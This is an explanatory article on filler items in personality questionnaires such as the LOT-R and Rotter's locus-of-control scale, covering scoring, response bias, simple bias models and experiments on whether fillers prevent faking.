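# Filler items in personality questionnaires: hiding what a test measures, from people and from language models

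## What filler items are and which questionnaires use them

A filler item is a question in a psychological questionnaire that does not count toward the respondent's score. Test authors include fillers to make the questionnaire's purpose harder to see, because people who know what a test measures may adjust their answers, deliberately or without noticing. Personality researchers have used fillers since at least the 1960s. Some researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models (the systems behind chatbots), whose training data may include both the items and the scoring key.

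The Life Orientation Test-Revised (LOT-R), for example, is a ten-item measure of optimism that Scheier, Carver and Bridges published in 1994. University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)*, a page where the test's authors share it with other researchers, lists all ten items and puts the four fillers in brackets. Respondents choose one of five answers to each statement, from "I agree a lot" to "I disagree a lot". Three statements are optimistic and three are pessimistic. The fillers concern relaxing, friends, keeping busy and not getting upset, and none of them mentions the future.

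### Scoring one respondent

Under the scoring rules in Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism*, each answer on the LOT-R has a value from 0 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). Items 3, 7 and 9 are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates low optimism. The scorer subtracts the values of these answers from 4 so that a high number always indicates optimism.

| Item | Statement, in paraphrase | Anna's answer | Value | Points |
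|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expects the best in uncertain times | Agrees a little | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Relaxes easily | Agrees a lot | – | filler |
| 3 | If something can go wrong, it will | Disagrees a little | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4 | Is always optimistic about the future | Neither | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Enjoys friends a lot | Agrees a lot | – | filler |
| 6 | Finds it important to keep busy | Agrees a little | – | filler |
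| 7 | Hardly ever expects to get their way | Disagrees a lot | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 8 | Does not get upset too easily | Disagrees a little | – | filler |
| 9 | Rarely counts on good things | Agrees a little | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 10 | Expects more good than bad overall | Agrees a lot | 4 | 4 |

Anna's total is 17 out of a possible 24. If the scorer had forgotten to reverse the three pessimistic items, it would have been 13. Changing any of her four filler answers would not affect the total.

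Anna's score of 17 is somewhat above the averages reported in the 1994 paper, which were 14.33 for students and 15.16 for patients who had bypass surgery. PsyToolkit, a website that hosts a version of the test, reproduces these figures. The test's developers set no cut-off for calling someone an optimist and treat the score as a continuous dimension. They also suggest separate subtotals for researchers who want to know whether affirming optimism differs from rejecting pessimism. Anna's would be 9 and 8, each out of 12.

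### What the score is supposed to mean

The LOT-R's construct, the psychological attribute it is designed to measure, is optimism. *Effects of Optimism on Psychological and Physical Well-Being* (Scheier and Carver, 1992) defines optimism as a tendency to believe that one will generally experience good rather than bad outcomes in life. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the test relies on self-report, which means that people describe themselves. An open textbook on scale design from EdTech Books calls self-report the best and possibly the only way to get data on traits and attitudes. It also explains that one question is not enough, because a trait is a complex abstraction and each item captures a different aspect of it.

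Self-report is open to response bias, which is any systematic influence on the answers other than the construct. One form is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with items whatever their content. The LOT-R counters this by including three optimistic items and three pessimistic ones, which are reverse-scored. A person who agrees a lot with every statement earns 12 points on the optimistic items and none on the pessimistic ones, which is the middle of the range. If all six scored items were optimistic, the same person would get the maximum of 24.

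Reverse-keyed items help much less against socially desirable responding, which means answering so as to look good, deliberately or not. Someone who wants to appear optimistic only has to agree with the cheerful statements and disagree with the gloomy ones. To do that on purpose, though, they have to work out that the questionnaire measures optimism, and fillers are supposed to make that harder.

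A questionnaire's transparency is how easily a respondent can work out what it measures. The scored items of the LOT-R are very transparent. Item 4, for example, contains the word "optimistic". Scheier and Carver themselves describe the items of the original test as "high in face validity", meaning they look like what they measure. One consequence is that respondents can fake a better score. In the thesis *Fakability and validity of the Life Orientation Test*, 27 undergraduates told to "fake good" (to make a good impression on purpose) scored significantly higher on the original test than 26 undergraduates who were not told to do so.

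Fillers could change the impression the whole questionnaire makes, though they leave the wording of item 4 unchanged. A person who has just answered questions about friends and keeping busy might take it for a general survey of temperament. Another way to disguise a test is to write subtle items, which count toward the score, unlike fillers, but have no obvious link to the construct they measure.

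When psychologists argue about disguise, one of the two standards they use to judge a score is reliability, its consistency across items or over time. They usually summarise internal consistency, how strongly the scored items correlate with one another, with Cronbach's alpha, where values nearer 1 mean stronger agreement. For the LOT-R, Carnegie Mellon University lists an alpha of 0.78 among 2,055 undergraduates and a correlation of 0.79 between two sittings 28 months apart. The second figure deserves less weight because it comes from only 21 students.

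Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct, and a good alpha does not guarantee it. If some people care more than others about seeming cheerful, they would give more optimistic answers to all six items. The answers would then correlate more strongly, and alpha would rise, even though the score measured optimism no better.

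Scheier and Carver face a version of this problem in their own review. Students who scored high on the original test reported fewer physical symptoms, but they may only have been saying that they were healthier. Evidence that doesn't rely on self-report is stronger here. In a study of men who had coronary bypass surgery, those who had scored as optimists beforehand were generally quicker to sit up in bed and walk around the room, and the rehabilitation staff rated their recovery as better.

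### Unscored items with other jobs

Some other items, such as attention checks, also stay out of the trait score and are easy to mistake for fillers. Researchers use attention checks to catch people who are not reading. *The Conscientious Responders Scale* (Marjanovic, Struthers and colleagues, 2017) presents five "instructional items" for this purpose, which tell the respondent how to answer. Someone who responds at random will miss many of them. Researchers therefore need the answers to attention checks, though they can usually discard the answers to fillers.

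A lie scale consists of statements about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as gossiping occasionally. A respondent who denies all of them is probably describing themselves too favorably. Researchers add these answers up into a separate score, which they use to question or correct the trait score. Warm-up items are easy opening items that let people get used to the format, and they don't have to hide what the test measures.

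The word "filler" has a different meaning in reaction-time research. *The mechanism of filler items in the response time concealed information test* (Lukács and Ansorge, 2021) studies a computer task for detecting hidden knowledge. The examinee sees words one at a time and presses one key for a designated target word and another for everything else. If a murderer used a knife, "knife" appears among other weapons, and an examinee who recognises it as the murder weapon tends to respond to it more slowly. Fillers in this task are extra words, such as "FAMILIAR" or "OTHER", which the examinee must also sort with the two keys.

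In experiments with 511 participants, Lukács and Ansorge investigated why these extra words make the test more accurate. The meaning of the fillers played a part, but simple arrow-like symbols helped too. One explanation they consider is that examinees can no longer just watch for the target, so they must process every word more deeply, including the incriminating one. The extra words work by making the examinee's reaction larger rather than by hiding what the test measures, so we can infer little from these findings about fillers in a personality questionnaire.

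### How many fillers, and for what reason

Questionnaire fillers make up between a fifth and two fifths of the items in five well-known scales.

| Scale | Items | Scored | Fillers | Purpose of the fillers, as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotter's I-E scale (1966) | 29 | 23 | 6 (21%) | To make the test's purpose "more ambiguous" |
| Life Orientation Test (1985) | 12 | 8 | 4 (33%) | No reason in the authors' 1992 description |
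| LOT-R (1994) | 10 | 6 | 4 (40%) | To "obscure the scale's purpose", in a test vendor's words |
| Hope Scale (1991) | 12 | 8 | 4 (33%) | No reason in a university's summary |
| Empathy Quotient (2004) | 60 | 40 | 20 (33%) | "Filler/control items", a label in the abstract |

Julian Rotter's Internal-External (I-E) scale is the oldest of the five questionnaires and has the most clearly stated reason for its fillers. It measures whether people think that what happens to them depends on their own conduct or on luck and powerful others. Each item is a pair of statements, and the respondent picks the one that seems truer. The score is the number of "external" choices across 23 pairs. UC San Diego, which publishes the full scale, marks the other six pairs as fillers and says they are there to make the test's purpose ambiguous.

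Rotter's fillers blend in well because, like the scored pairs, they are opinions about society and human nature, written in the same style. One filler pair contrasts heredity with experience as the main influence on personality, and another gives views for and against sport in high school. The scored pairs cover topics such as wars, politicians and unfair exams. The first pair, on whether parents punish children too much or too little, is a filler, so it also serves as a warm-up. Psychologists later ran experiments to test whether respondents can work out what the scale measures despite the fillers.

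The original Life Orientation Test has eight scored statements and four fillers, according to Scheier and Carver, who wrote it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists 12 items with a top score of 32, which fits eight items at four points each. Carnegie Mellon University lists 13 items, nine of them scored, but eight is the right number for the published test. Nine scored items would give a maximum of 36, so totals from the two versions are not comparable.

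Scheier and Carver say little about the purpose of these fillers. Their 1992 description of the original test mentions the four fillers without explaining them, and their page for the LOT-R only labels them. The phrase about obscuring the purpose comes from NovoPsych, a company that supplies psychological tests. Other researchers have found a statistical use for the LOT-R fillers, including Vautier, Raufaste and Cariou in a 2003 study. The abstract of that study appears in the Fetzer Institute's *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*.

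The Hope Scale, by the psychologist C. R. Snyder and colleagues, can be disguised with a neutral title as well as fillers. According to the University of Pennsylvania, it has four items on agency (the energy to pursue goals), four on pathways (finding ways to reach them) and four fillers. CIC, an association of American colleges, tells researchers in its *Hope Scale* (2025) to present it to respondents as "The Future Scale". A neutral title adds no reading time. If the title alone kept respondents from thinking about hope, the fillers would be unnecessary, and a study that used both could not show which one had worked.

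The Hope Scale's fillers are also easier to spot than Rotter's. They concern feeling tired, losing arguments, worrying about one's health and worrying in general. All eight scored items describe a capable person who meets goals and finds a way round problems, so an attentive respondent could tell the two kinds apart by tone alone. Because none of the scored items is reverse-keyed, a person who agrees with everything scores as extremely hopeful.

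Some versions of the Empathy Quotient have filler items and others don't. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004) describe 40 empathy items and 20 "filler/control items" in *The Empathy Quotient*. In a copy with the scoring key, *The Empathy Quotient (EQ) (60 item version)*, the second and third statements are about preferring animals to humans and keeping up with fashion, and every answer to them scores zero. The Autism Research Centre's form, *Empathy Quotient (EQ) for Adults* (2024), omits both statements, and NovoPsych describes a 40-item version with no fillers. If a study reports only that participants "completed the Empathy Quotient", readers therefore can't tell whether the questionnaire included fillers to disguise its purpose. Both the 60-item copy and the Autism Research Centre's form also have "empathy" in the heading, which would undo much of any disguise if a researcher handed them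 out unchanged.

Researchers sometimes write fillers for a single study. Flynn, Noone and Sarma (2018), in *An exploration of the link between adult attachment and problematic Facebook use*, surveyed 717 adult Facebook users about habits such as comparing themselves with others and managing the impression they make. To keep participants from recognizing the purpose of the questions and changing their answers, they added "distractor items" to each Facebook measure, such as a statement about liking to change one's profile picture.

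Flynn and colleagues could not have hidden the topic, because they recruited participants largely through Facebook, asked them to keep their profiles open during the survey, and adapted existing scales so that the items referred to Facebook. At most, the distractors could hide which habits the researchers considered problematic. The profile-picture item is also similar to one of those habits, impression management, which the researchers illustrate with putting filters on uploaded photos. This trade-off is awkward for anyone who writes fillers. An item on an unrelated subject is easy to recognize as filler, while a convincing one has to resemble the scored items, and the more it resembles them, the more likely it is to involve the construct it should hide.

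## How hiding the purpose is supposed to reduce response bias

The argument for fillers is a chain of four claims. If any of them fails, the researcher has made the questionnaire longer for little or no benefit. For the LOT-R the chain goes like this:

1. Fillers make the construct harder to identify. This assumes that people judge the questionnaire as a whole, because item 4 gives the answer away by itself. It also assumes that a title or a consent form hasn't already told them.
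2. A respondent who hasn't identified optimism as the construct can't aim answers at it. This assumes that people need to know the construct before they can improve their score.
3. Less aiming means less bias. This assumes that aiming causes a good part of the bias in the first place.
4. Less bias means a more valid score. This assumes that the bias only gets in the way, and tells the researcher nothing useful about the respondent.

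Experiments on whether respondents can tell what a test measures despite the fillers address the first claim, and comparisons of disguised with open tests address the last. Most of the evidence on the second and third claims comes from research on why people adjust their answers and how job applicants do it.

### Two motives for adjusting answers

The more familiar motive is wanting to look good. In *Response Biases*, a set of lecture slides on psychological measurement, Newsom (2025) gives the example of a job applicant asked whether they are a hard worker. Newsom lists a "nonobvious purpose" among the remedies, along with anonymity and more neutral wording.

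The other motive is wanting to help the researcher. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to be a "good subject". To find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it, his group gave volunteers 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, cards told the volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one, and they continued for several hours. Afterwards they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. Orne calls this work highly informal, with only three or four people in each group, but it shows how readily people supply a purpose when they can't see one.

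Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to the subject, including campus rumors, the laboratory and the procedure itself. In one of his earlier studies, an experimental effect appeared only among subjects who could state the hypothesis. This fits the claim that people must identify what is being studied before they can adjust their responses to it. The result isn't conclusive, because subjects may have noticed the effect in themselves and worked out the hypothesis from it.

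Orne also thought it inconceivable that a subject would form no hypothesis at all. If so, fillers can at most make respondents' theories about the test differ, so that their answers don't all shift in the same direction. Though he had no data on questionnaires, Orne suspected that demand characteristics are strongest when they convey the purpose effectively but not obviously, since people who see exactly what the experimenter expects may try especially hard to be honest. If he was right, a weak disguise could be worse than none, because it would turn an obvious purpose into a half-hidden one.

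Later research suggests that the wish to help has a modest effect on average. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation (g = 0.21), though the effect varied between studies. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers were trying to show. Telling them did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to respond as the researchers expected did not consistently change them.

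Respondents who want to help the researcher may realize that the LOT-R measures optimism, but they still don't know whether the researcher hopes for a high score or a low one. They can easily tell which answers would make them look good, so the desire to look good is probably the bigger problem for a test like this.

### What job applicants manage to work out

Job applicants have a strong reason to look good, and psychologists have studied how well they can tell what an employer is assessing. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011) review this research in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* and define the "ability to identify criteria" as a person's ability to correctly perceive what evaluators are looking for. To measure it, researchers ask candidates after each exercise to write down what they think the assessors were rating. Trained raters then compare these guesses with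 the real criteria and score the match from 0 to 3.

*Responding to personality tests in a selection context* (Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2012) reports that candidates identify, on average, about a third to a half of the criteria they are assessed on. Those who identify more also tend to do better. Kleinmann and colleagues report correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 between this ability and candidates' results across interviews, personality inventories and assessment centers (sets of work exercises that assessors watch and rate). In one study, the same people got better ratings on the criteria they had identified than on those they had missed, which is harder to explain by general intelligence. Leugnerova (2016) points out that a motivated applicant who misjudges what is being assessed may adjust their self-presentation to fit the wrong guess.

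Knowing what a test measures doesn't always change people's answers much. *Does understanding what a test measures make a difference?* is about a situational judgment test, which asks people how they would respond to situations described in writing. The ability to work out what the test measures, called the ability to identify criteria, had only a small effect on the answers. In a second study, with 491 participants, this ability had a small correlation with scores under low-stakes instructions and none under high-stakes instructions. If people used it to look good, we would expect a stronger correlation when the stakes were high.

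The experiment by Klehe and colleagues comes closest to the situation fillers are meant for. They put 149 graduates and students through a two-day simulated selection for a management trainee job, which included a 60-item questionnaire on five broad personality traits. The participants rated themselves significantly higher on 52 of the 60 items than a comparison group of 11,724 people who had answered in low-stakes studies. The average participant would have ranked at the 87th percentile of that group for conscientiousness and the 82nd for emotional stability. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in personality, since people who sign up for applicant training could be unusually conscientious.

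This questionnaire has 12 items per trait, so for anyone interested only in conscientiousness, the other 48 items are in effect fillers. They make up 80% of the test, twice the share of fillers in the LOT-R, and they did not prevent a large inflation of the conscientiousness score. However, they also describe traits that employers like, so they were not designed as a disguise.

Klehe and colleagues suggest that the inflation occurs because applicants form a picture of the ideal employee and compare each item with it. They found that participants who were better at identifying criteria also gave answers that matched this picture more closely (a standardized path of 0.54, where 0 would mean no relation). But these criteria were planning, leadership and cooperation, which participants had to detect in the work exercises, and nobody asked them to name the traits in the questionnaire. They were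 apparently helped by a good sense of what employers want, which filler items don't hide.

### A simple model

A simple model shows how much fillers could achieve if the chain held. Its numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

bias = r × m × d

Here r is the chance that a respondent identifies the construct, and m is the strength of their motive to adjust the answers, from 0 to 1. The full shift, d, is the number of points that a fully motivated respondent who knew the construct would add to their score. Suppose d is 6 points on the LOT-R's range of 0 to 24 and m is 0.5. If nine in ten respondents identify the construct, the average bias is 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7 points. If fillers reduce that to seven in ten, the bias falls to 0.7 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.1 points.

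The fillers removed 0.6 points of bias and left 2.1. Because the terms multiply, the benefit also depends on how much people care. In an anonymous survey with m at 0.1, the same fillers would remove 0.12 points, a barely noticeable amount. In a job application with m at 1, they would remove 1.2 points but leave a bias of 4.2.

A researcher could also try to lower the motive, m. Some employers warn applicants not to fake, and *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) classifies these warnings by whether they address the ability, the opportunity or the motivation to fake. In the model, a warning that halved m from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the bias to 1.35 points without any fillers.

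In the model, respondents who don't identify the construct show no bias, an assumption that favors fillers. Suppose instead that they choose whatever sounds good, and that at full motivation this adds 4 points, compared with 6 for respondents who identify the construct. The average bias is then 0.5 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4) = 2.9 points without fillers and 0.5 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4) = 2.7 points with them. Fillers now reduce the average bias by 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

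### When bias makes a score less valid

How much response bias matters depends on how the researcher uses the scores. If it raises every respondent's score by 2 points, a researcher who compares the group's average with published averages will overestimate how optimistic the group is. But the differences between respondents' scores stay the same, so the correlation between the score and any outcome, such as recovery from surgery, doesn't change.

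Bias that differs between people does affect correlations. Suppose each score is the sum of a true level and a bias, and the bias is independent of both the true level and the outcome. Then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(variance of true levels ÷ (variance of true levels + variance of bias))

Suppose the true levels have a standard deviation of 4 points and the bias has a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 16 and 9, which add up to 25. The square root of 16/25 is 0.8, so a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40.

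Fillers can therefore create differences in bias that weren't there before, if they mislead some respondents and not others. In the model, if everyone has a motive of 0.5, those who identify the construct add 3 points and the rest add none. The variance of the bias is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3² = 0.81 when r is 0.9, but 0.7 × 0.3 × 3² = 1.89 when r is 0.7, more than twice as much. If instead half the respondents are fully motivated and the other half don't care, the average motive is still 0.5, but the motivated respondents who identify the construct add 6 points each, and misleading some of them reduces the variance slightly. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 4 for the true levels.

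| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in both cases | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Correlation if everyone is half motivated | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Correlation if half are fully motivated and half not at all | 0.40 | 0.41 |

So fillers can lower the average bias and still make the score a slightly worse predictor. The correlation changes so little either way that a researcher would need a very large sample to detect the difference.

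The formula also requires the bias to be unrelated to the outcome, which often isn't true. When the outcome is another self-report, the same wish to look good may influence both, and Newsom notes that this can inflate the correlation between them. Suppose two traits are unrelated, each with a variance of 16, and the same bias, with a variance of 9, enters both scores. The scores will correlate at 9/25, or 0.36. Reducing the bias would bring the correlation closer to its true value of zero.

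Response bias can also help predict performance. In the simulated selection, Klehe and colleagues found that people whose answers more closely fitted the ideal employee also did better in the work exercises (a path coefficient of 0.29). The coefficient fell to 0.03 once the researchers accounted for how well people could identify the criteria they were being assessed on. People who were good at this apparently both polished their answers and performed well. Removing the bias would make the score a purer measure of personality, but might make it less useful to an employer who only wants to predict performance. However, the exercises only simulated a job, and this ability may help less with ordinary work.

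In 2012, Klehe and colleagues treated it as established that faking does not reduce how well personality tests predict performance among applicants. But a more recent meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, shows consistently higher validity when little depends on the result. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, also conclude that the meta-analytic evidence supports a decline in validity from faking. This makes reducing bias more worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether fillers are a good way to do it.

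### Biases that fillers leave alone

Even if all four claims held, fillers would not reduce some kinds of bias. One kind arises when an item itself shows which answer looks better. If an item says that someone rarely counts on good things happening, a respondent can tell that agreeing sounds gloomy without knowing that the test measures optimism. A job applicant has a further reason to disagree. In Klehe and colleagues' data, a group of items about being energetic, optimistic and active reflected the picture of an ideal employee about as strongly as the conscientiousness items did.

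Hiding the purpose also can't reduce acquiescence, because a person who tends to agree with everything does so regardless of what the test measures. The usual remedy is to include reverse-keyed items, as the LOT-R does. Newsom notes that these cancel the effect fully only if the regular and reverse-keyed items are equal in number and strength.

Newsom, following the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, distinguishes impression management, which is trying to look good to others, from self-deception, which is an unrealistically positive view of oneself. Hiding what a test measures doesn't reduce bias from self-deception, because people who deceive themselves believe their answers and would give the same ones if they knew what it measured. This bias is especially hard to deal with in a test of optimism, since people with too rosy a view of themselves may also have a rosy view of their future, which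 is part of what the test is meant to measure.

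## Experiments on whether fillers hide the purpose

Rotter added six fillers to his I-E scale to make its purpose more ambiguous, and researchers still describe them that way. *Avoid and Rule*, a recent paper on introverted personality, calls them items "designed to mask the scale's intent". In 1976, two psychologists tested whether the fillers hide the scale's purpose and found no evidence that they do.

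In *Filler items and social desirability in Rotter's locus of control scale*, Kestenbaum and Hammersla reported three experiments with undergraduate psychology students. The first compared the scores of 145 students on versions of the scale with and without the fillers. In the second, 210 students answered under standard instructions or instructions to fake good, again with and without fillers. In the third, students tried to work out what the scale was for. The fillers did not change the scores, stop students from faking good, or make the purpose harder to identify.

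In *Effekte von Bewerbungsinstruktionen und Subskalenextraktion in der Fragebogendiagnostik*, a German paper on job-applicant instructions, Krampen (1993) cites the 1976 work when he concludes that fillers can't reduce this kind of distortion.

The first experiment shows little by itself, because students who don't care how they come across will give the same answers whether or not they know what the test measures. Even fillers that hid the purpose perfectly might leave their scores unchanged. The second experiment gave students a reason to adjust their answers, and the third directly tested whether the fillers hid the purpose.

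The fillers had no measurable effect in the third experiment, but the abstract doesn't include the number of students who identified the test's purpose, so there are two possible explanations. If most students identified it with or without fillers, the fillers didn't hide it. If very few did, the purpose was already unclear without fillers, and students in the second experiment must have faked good without knowing what the test measured. Men and women differed in how well they knew the purpose, so the students can't all have been right or all wrong.

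Students could also have faked the scale even if they were wrong about what it measured. In one scored pair, they choose between a statement that the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck and one that misfortunes result from people's own mistakes. De Brabander, Hellemans and Boone (1999), in *Selection-Pressure Induces a Shift Towards More Internal Scores*, point out that the "internal" answers on this scale also convey self-confidence and optimism, while the "external" ones sound fatalistic. A student who thought the scale measured confidence would still pick the internal answers when faking.

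### What the 1976 samples could have missed

A finding of "no difference" is only as informative as the sample is large. When a study compares two groups, the smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Kestenbaum and Hammersla's abstract gives no group sizes or averages. If the 145 students in the first experiment split evenly, the formula gives 0.47 standard deviations.

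The standard deviation of honest I-E scores was a little over 3 points in De Brabander and colleagues' data, so 0.47 standard deviations is about 1.5 points on a scale that runs from 0 to 23. If fillers changed the average score by 1 point, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting the change.

The second experiment was less sensitive still for the question that matters most, which is whether fillers shrink the gap between honest and faked scores. To answer it, the researchers had to compare one difference with another. With four equal groups, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 0.77 standard deviations. Scores also spread out more when people fake, so this comes to about 3 points. De Brabander and colleagues' students shifted by about 5 points when they imagined applying for a position. If students in 1976 faked to a similar extent, the fillers would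 have had to remove about three fifths of the shift before the experiment could be relied on to show it. (The experiment would have been more sensitive if each student answered under both instructions.)

Six fillers probably would not do that much. In the earlier illustration, fillers reduced the share of people who identify the construct from nine in ten to seven in ten, which removed only about a fifth of the bias. If the bias is 5 points, that is a reduction of 1.1 points. A researcher would need about 1,650 students in four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that small.

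Testing whether fillers hide the purpose takes far fewer people. About 120 students, half of them given fillers, would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70% in the share who identify the purpose. Detecting a fall to 80% would require about 400. The third experiment could therefore be the most informative of the three, but the abstract doesn't give its sample size.

So the 1976 results suggest that fillers do not have a large effect, but they do not rule out a small one. The participants were also psychology students, who may have heard of Rotter's theory in lectures and so been unusually hard to mislead.

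### Faking on the Life Orientation Test

The faking study on the original Life Orientation Test seems at first to support the same conclusion. Students told to fake good scored higher than students who got no special instructions, even though four of the test's 12 items are fillers. The abstract gives no averages, but with groups of 27 and 26, a difference normally reaches statistical significance only if it is at least 0.55 standard deviations, so the difference was fairly large.

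But all 53 students took the test with its fillers, so we can't tell whether the fake-good group would have raised their scores even more without them. To find out, a researcher would need two more groups, one honest and one faking, who answer only the eight scored items. Kestenbaum and Hammersla's second experiment made this comparison for the I-E scale, but nobody seems to have done it for the Life Orientation Test or the LOT-R.

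*Fakability and validity of the Life Orientation Test* includes one comparison relevant to transparency. The same students also completed the Gottschalk-Gleser Hope Scale (unrelated to Snyder's Hope Scale), which measures optimism by content analysis, scoring a person's own words instead of their agreement with set statements. On this scale, the students who were trying to fake good did not score significantly higher than the others.

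The sample is too small to support the thesis's conclusion that the Gottschalk-Gleser scale can't be faked. With groups this small, a difference must be at least about 0.77 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily miss moderate faking. The contrast between the two tests does fit the thesis's explanation that people can fake the Life Orientation Test because it's obvious what its items measure.

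### Too few fillers, or too little motive?

A defender of fillers could object that Rotter used too few. His scale has nearly four scored pairs for every filler, so respondents repeatedly see the same contrast between personal responsibility and luck. They could also object that students in a psychology experiment have little reason to distort their answers, so fillers would have little distortion to prevent.

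De Brabander and colleagues used a Dutch translation of the I-E scale with 14 fillers, which they say they included to make its purpose more obscure. Fillers made up 38% of the items, compared with 21% in the original. The researchers first asked economics and medical students to answer honestly at the start of a class. A week later, they gave the students the questionnaire again without warning and randomly varied the instructions. They again asked some students to answer honestly. They asked the others to answer as if applying for an attractive managerial job (in economics) or for a hospital apprenticeship (in medicine).

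| Group | Average, first time | Average, second time | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, honest both times | 13.2 | 12.8 | 0.74 |
| Economics, imagined job application | 14.5 | 7.6 | −0.06 |
| Medicine, honest both times | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.78 |
| Medicine, imagined apprenticeship | 12.5 | 8.6 | 0.53 |

A lower score means more internal answers. On the second occasion, the imagined applicants scored 5.2 points lower than the honest group in economics and 4.7 points lower in medicine. Among the imagined applicants in economics, the first score did not predict the second. This group had only 20 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, but even the top of that range is well below the honest group's 0.74.

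The applicants' answers became more consistent, with Cronbach's alpha rising from 0.54 to 0.81 in economics and from 0.63 to 0.83 in medicine. An alpha that high means that, despite the 14 fillers, students who chose internal answers on some scored pairs tended to choose them on the others too. They may not have known that the test measured locus of control, since they could have picked whichever statement in each pair sounded more confident. Whether they knew made little difference to the result, because picking the more confident statement leads to the same answers as deliberately picking the internal one.

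More than doubling the number of fillers therefore did not make the scale hard to fake. People also inflated their conscientiousness scores in Klehe and colleagues' much longer questionnaire, described earlier. But neither study had a group that answered without the extra items, so fillers could still have reduced the shift somewhat. De Brabander and colleagues' students had also seen the questionnaire a week before, which gave them more time to work out what it was about.

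The objection about motive is a fair criticism of the first 1976 experiment. It's weaker against the second, where the instructions gave participants a motive, and weaker still against the study by De Brabander and colleagues, whose students had a specific goal to imagine. Real applicants have more to gain than students who are pretending, so they would probably try harder to work out what a questionnaire measures. A disguise that doesn't hinder the students is therefore unlikely to hinder applicants.

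### Later comparisons of mixed and grouped items

The only direct evidence is one paper with three experiments, all on the I-E scale. No one appears to have repeated the comparison since, on that scale or any other well-known questionnaire with fillers.

The closest later experiments change the order of the items. Long personality inventories usually mix the items of several scales, so each scale's items appear among others that could camouflage them. Grouping the items by scale removes this camouflage without removing any items. Krampen, Hense and Schneider (1992) did this in *Reliabilität und Validität von Fragebogenskalen bei Standardreihenfolge versus inhaltshomogener Blockbildung ihrer Items*. In their first study, 129 psychology students completed the German Freiburg Personality Inventory in either the mixed or the grouped order. In half the conditions, students received the standard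 instructions, and in the other half they were asked to imagine applying for a job.

Afterwards the students rated, on a six-point scale, how much they had thought about the purpose of the questionnaire. Under standard instructions, the average was 3.7 when the items were mixed and 4.8 when they were grouped. Under applicant instructions the gap was smaller, 4.1 against 4.5. Mixing the items apparently made people think less about the purpose, though perhaps the effect was weaker when they had something to gain. The ratings don't show whether anyone guessed the purpose correctly.

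Mixing the items did not reduce faking. With the items mixed, students who imagined applying for a job scored an average of 3.3 on nervousness, compared with 5.8 for those who answered normally. With the items grouped, the averages were 2.4 and 4.9. The imagined applicants thus scored 2.5 points lower in both orders, and their depression scores were also 2.5 points lower in both.

Krampen repeated the design in 1993 with a questionnaire on beliefs about competence and control, which is closer to Rotter's scale. He tested 165 psychology students in small groups and 247 adults who filled in the questionnaire at home. In both samples, people again reported thinking more about the purpose when the items were grouped. The applicant instructions lowered students' scores for belief in chance by 5.9 points in the mixed order and 3.5 in the grouped order, and adults' scores by 4.2 and 3.1 points.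 Some of this difference arose because grouping had already lowered the scores of people who weren't imagining an application. Still, neither sample showed any sign that mixing the items protects a score from people who want to improve it.

These experiments are an imperfect substitute for a test of fillers, because the surrounding items belonged to other scored scales and weren't written to disguise anything. Respondents in the grouped condition also saw every item of every scale, so they had as many constructs to consider as the other respondents. *Questionnaire Administration and Response Bias* (Janelt, Roth and Naudszus, 2023) examines whether people answer differently when personality measures come one after another or mixed together.

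### Asking respondents what a test measures

Researchers can easily check whether fillers hide a test's purpose by asking respondents at the end what they think it measures. In *Automatic or controlled*, a study of disbelief in free will, participants answered the 23 scored pairs of Rotter's scale without the fillers. They then answered a similar question about what they thought the researchers expected to find in each task and questionnaire.

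A question about the researchers' hypotheses doesn't test whether a filler worked, because a participant could see that the I-E scale is about control over one's life without knowing what the researchers predict. To check a filler, the researcher has to ask what the scale measures and decide in advance which answers count as correct. For the I-E scale, "whether you believe in luck" is surely close enough. "How confident you are" is harder to judge, because it is the wrong construct but would still tell a respondent how to improve their score.

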